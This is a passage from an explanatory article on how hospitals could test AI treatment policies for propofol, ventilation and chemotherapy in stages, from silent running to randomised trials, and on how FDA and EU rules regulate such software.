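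The human trials used two kinds of supervision. In the insulin trial, doctors decided whether to adopt each recommendation. In the brain stimulation trial, the policy made 600 decisions in a 20-minute session, so the experts could only watch the patient and be ready to intervene. The second kind suits propofol better. The anaesthetist would approve a target and a range of rates, and the policy would adjust the pump within those limits. Safety would then depend less on the anaesthetist spotting a bad dose and more on the limits, the alarms and how quickly the anaesthetist notices a change in the patient.

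### Testing in stages

A hospital can increase a policy's influence gradually, as Wang and colleagues did. The hospital should decide at the start what would make it stop, because a team that has worked on a policy for years will be tempted to explain away bad results.

The first stage is silent running, in which the policy receives live patient data and the software stores its recommendations without showing them to staff. This can reveal missing measurements, late laboratory results, and doses that fluctuate widely or exceed a limit. The IntelliLung ventilation study collects some of the same information. Silent running can't show how patients respond to the policy's doses, because nobody receives them. The hospital should stop if the policy recommends a dose that its own limits should have blocked, or if important inputs are often missing.

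The length of this stage depends heavily on the treatment. If a policy makes 30,000 recommendations without a gross error, and errors are independent, the true rate of gross errors is probably below one in 10,000. Collecting that many recommendations would take about 136 operations for propofol and about 2,300 patients, each treated for six months, for chemotherapy.

Next, clinicians see the advice and the software records what they do with it. This shows whether staff understand the recommendations and which ones they reject, but the override rate is hard to interpret. Suppose 2% of recommendations are unsafe and doctors react as they did in the simulated ward. Out of 1,000 recommendations, they would reject about 17 of the 20 unsafe ones and 284 of the 980 safe ones, so only about one override in 18 would involve an unsafe recommendation. Independent experts should therefore review a sample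 of both accepted and rejected advice. The hospital can also test staff in a simulator every few months with deliberately unsafe recommendations. It should suspend the advice if staff start to miss the unsafe ones, or if a patient is seriously harmed after a recommendation that the reviewers judge wrong.

In the third stage, the policy controls the treatment for short periods within narrow limits. A propofol policy might adjust the pump by up to 10% around the anaesthetist's rate during a stable part of the operation. Errors that build up can first appear at this stage, because the policy now has to deal with the results of its own choices. Gao and colleagues alternated their policies with constant stimulation in the same patient, which works when the effect of one session fades before the next. Propofol and some ventilator settings might allow a similar comparison. Chemotherapy doesn't,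 because each dose affects the patient for weeks, so an oncologist would have to go straight from supervised advice to a trial of small dose changes. The team would have reason to stop if clinicians had to take over more often than agreed beforehand, or took over too late to keep the patient within safe limits.

Only a randomised trial can show whether patients do better than under usual care. Festor and colleagues mention an alert for kidney injury that performed well on past records and then made outcomes worse in use. The trial should compare usual care with the whole system, including the clinicians who can overrule the policy. Doctors may learn from the policy's advice and treat the comparison group differently, so randomising whole units may be better than randomising individual patients. An independent committee should examine the results as they come in and stop the trial if the policy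 is clearly doing harm.

These trials have to be large. A ventilation trial would need about 3,100 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in mortality from 25% to 22%. Detecting rare harms takes many more patients. If 0.13% of patients are aware during surgery, detecting a doubling of that risk would take about 18,000 patients in each group. No first trial of a propofol policy will be that big, so hospitals would have to keep looking for cases of awareness after adopting the policy.

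### What regulators require

American law exempts some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device. To qualify, the software must not analyse signals from monitoring equipment, and clinicians must be able to review the basis of each recommendation so that they don't have to rely mainly on the software. FDA's guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software* treats urgent decisions as a problem for this exemption because clinicians may not have time for that review. A policy that uses data from an anaesthesia monitor or directs a ventilator is therefore likely to count as a device. Software that recommends chemotherapy doses is more likely to be exempt, but only if an oncologist can see why it recommends a dose, which is difficult with a neural network.

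FDA's 2023 guidance on closed-loop devices also covers policies that control a pump or ventilator. Researchers need an investigational device exemption from the agency before they can treat people in a study with an unapproved device of significant risk. Gao and colleagues had this exemption and approval from their university's ethics board.

When manufacturers first apply, FDA lets them submit a plan for retraining and other updates. The plan describes the changes, the tests each must pass and the risks involved. The manufacturer can then make those changes without applying again. The plan could cover routine retraining on new records, but a change that goes beyond it may need a new application.

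The European Union's Medical Device Regulation places software that informs treatment decisions in a higher risk class if a wrong decision could cause death or irreversible harm. It puts closed-loop treatment devices in the highest class, so an outside body would have to assess an automatic propofol controller before it could be sold. The manufacturer must also state the device's intended use, which could include conditions on supervision. For example, Festor and colleagues suggest that junior doctors use some tools only when they can reach a senior colleague.

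The EU's AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems, including human oversight, that will apply to many AI medical devices. Lawmakers have postponed these duties until 2 December 2027, or until 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).
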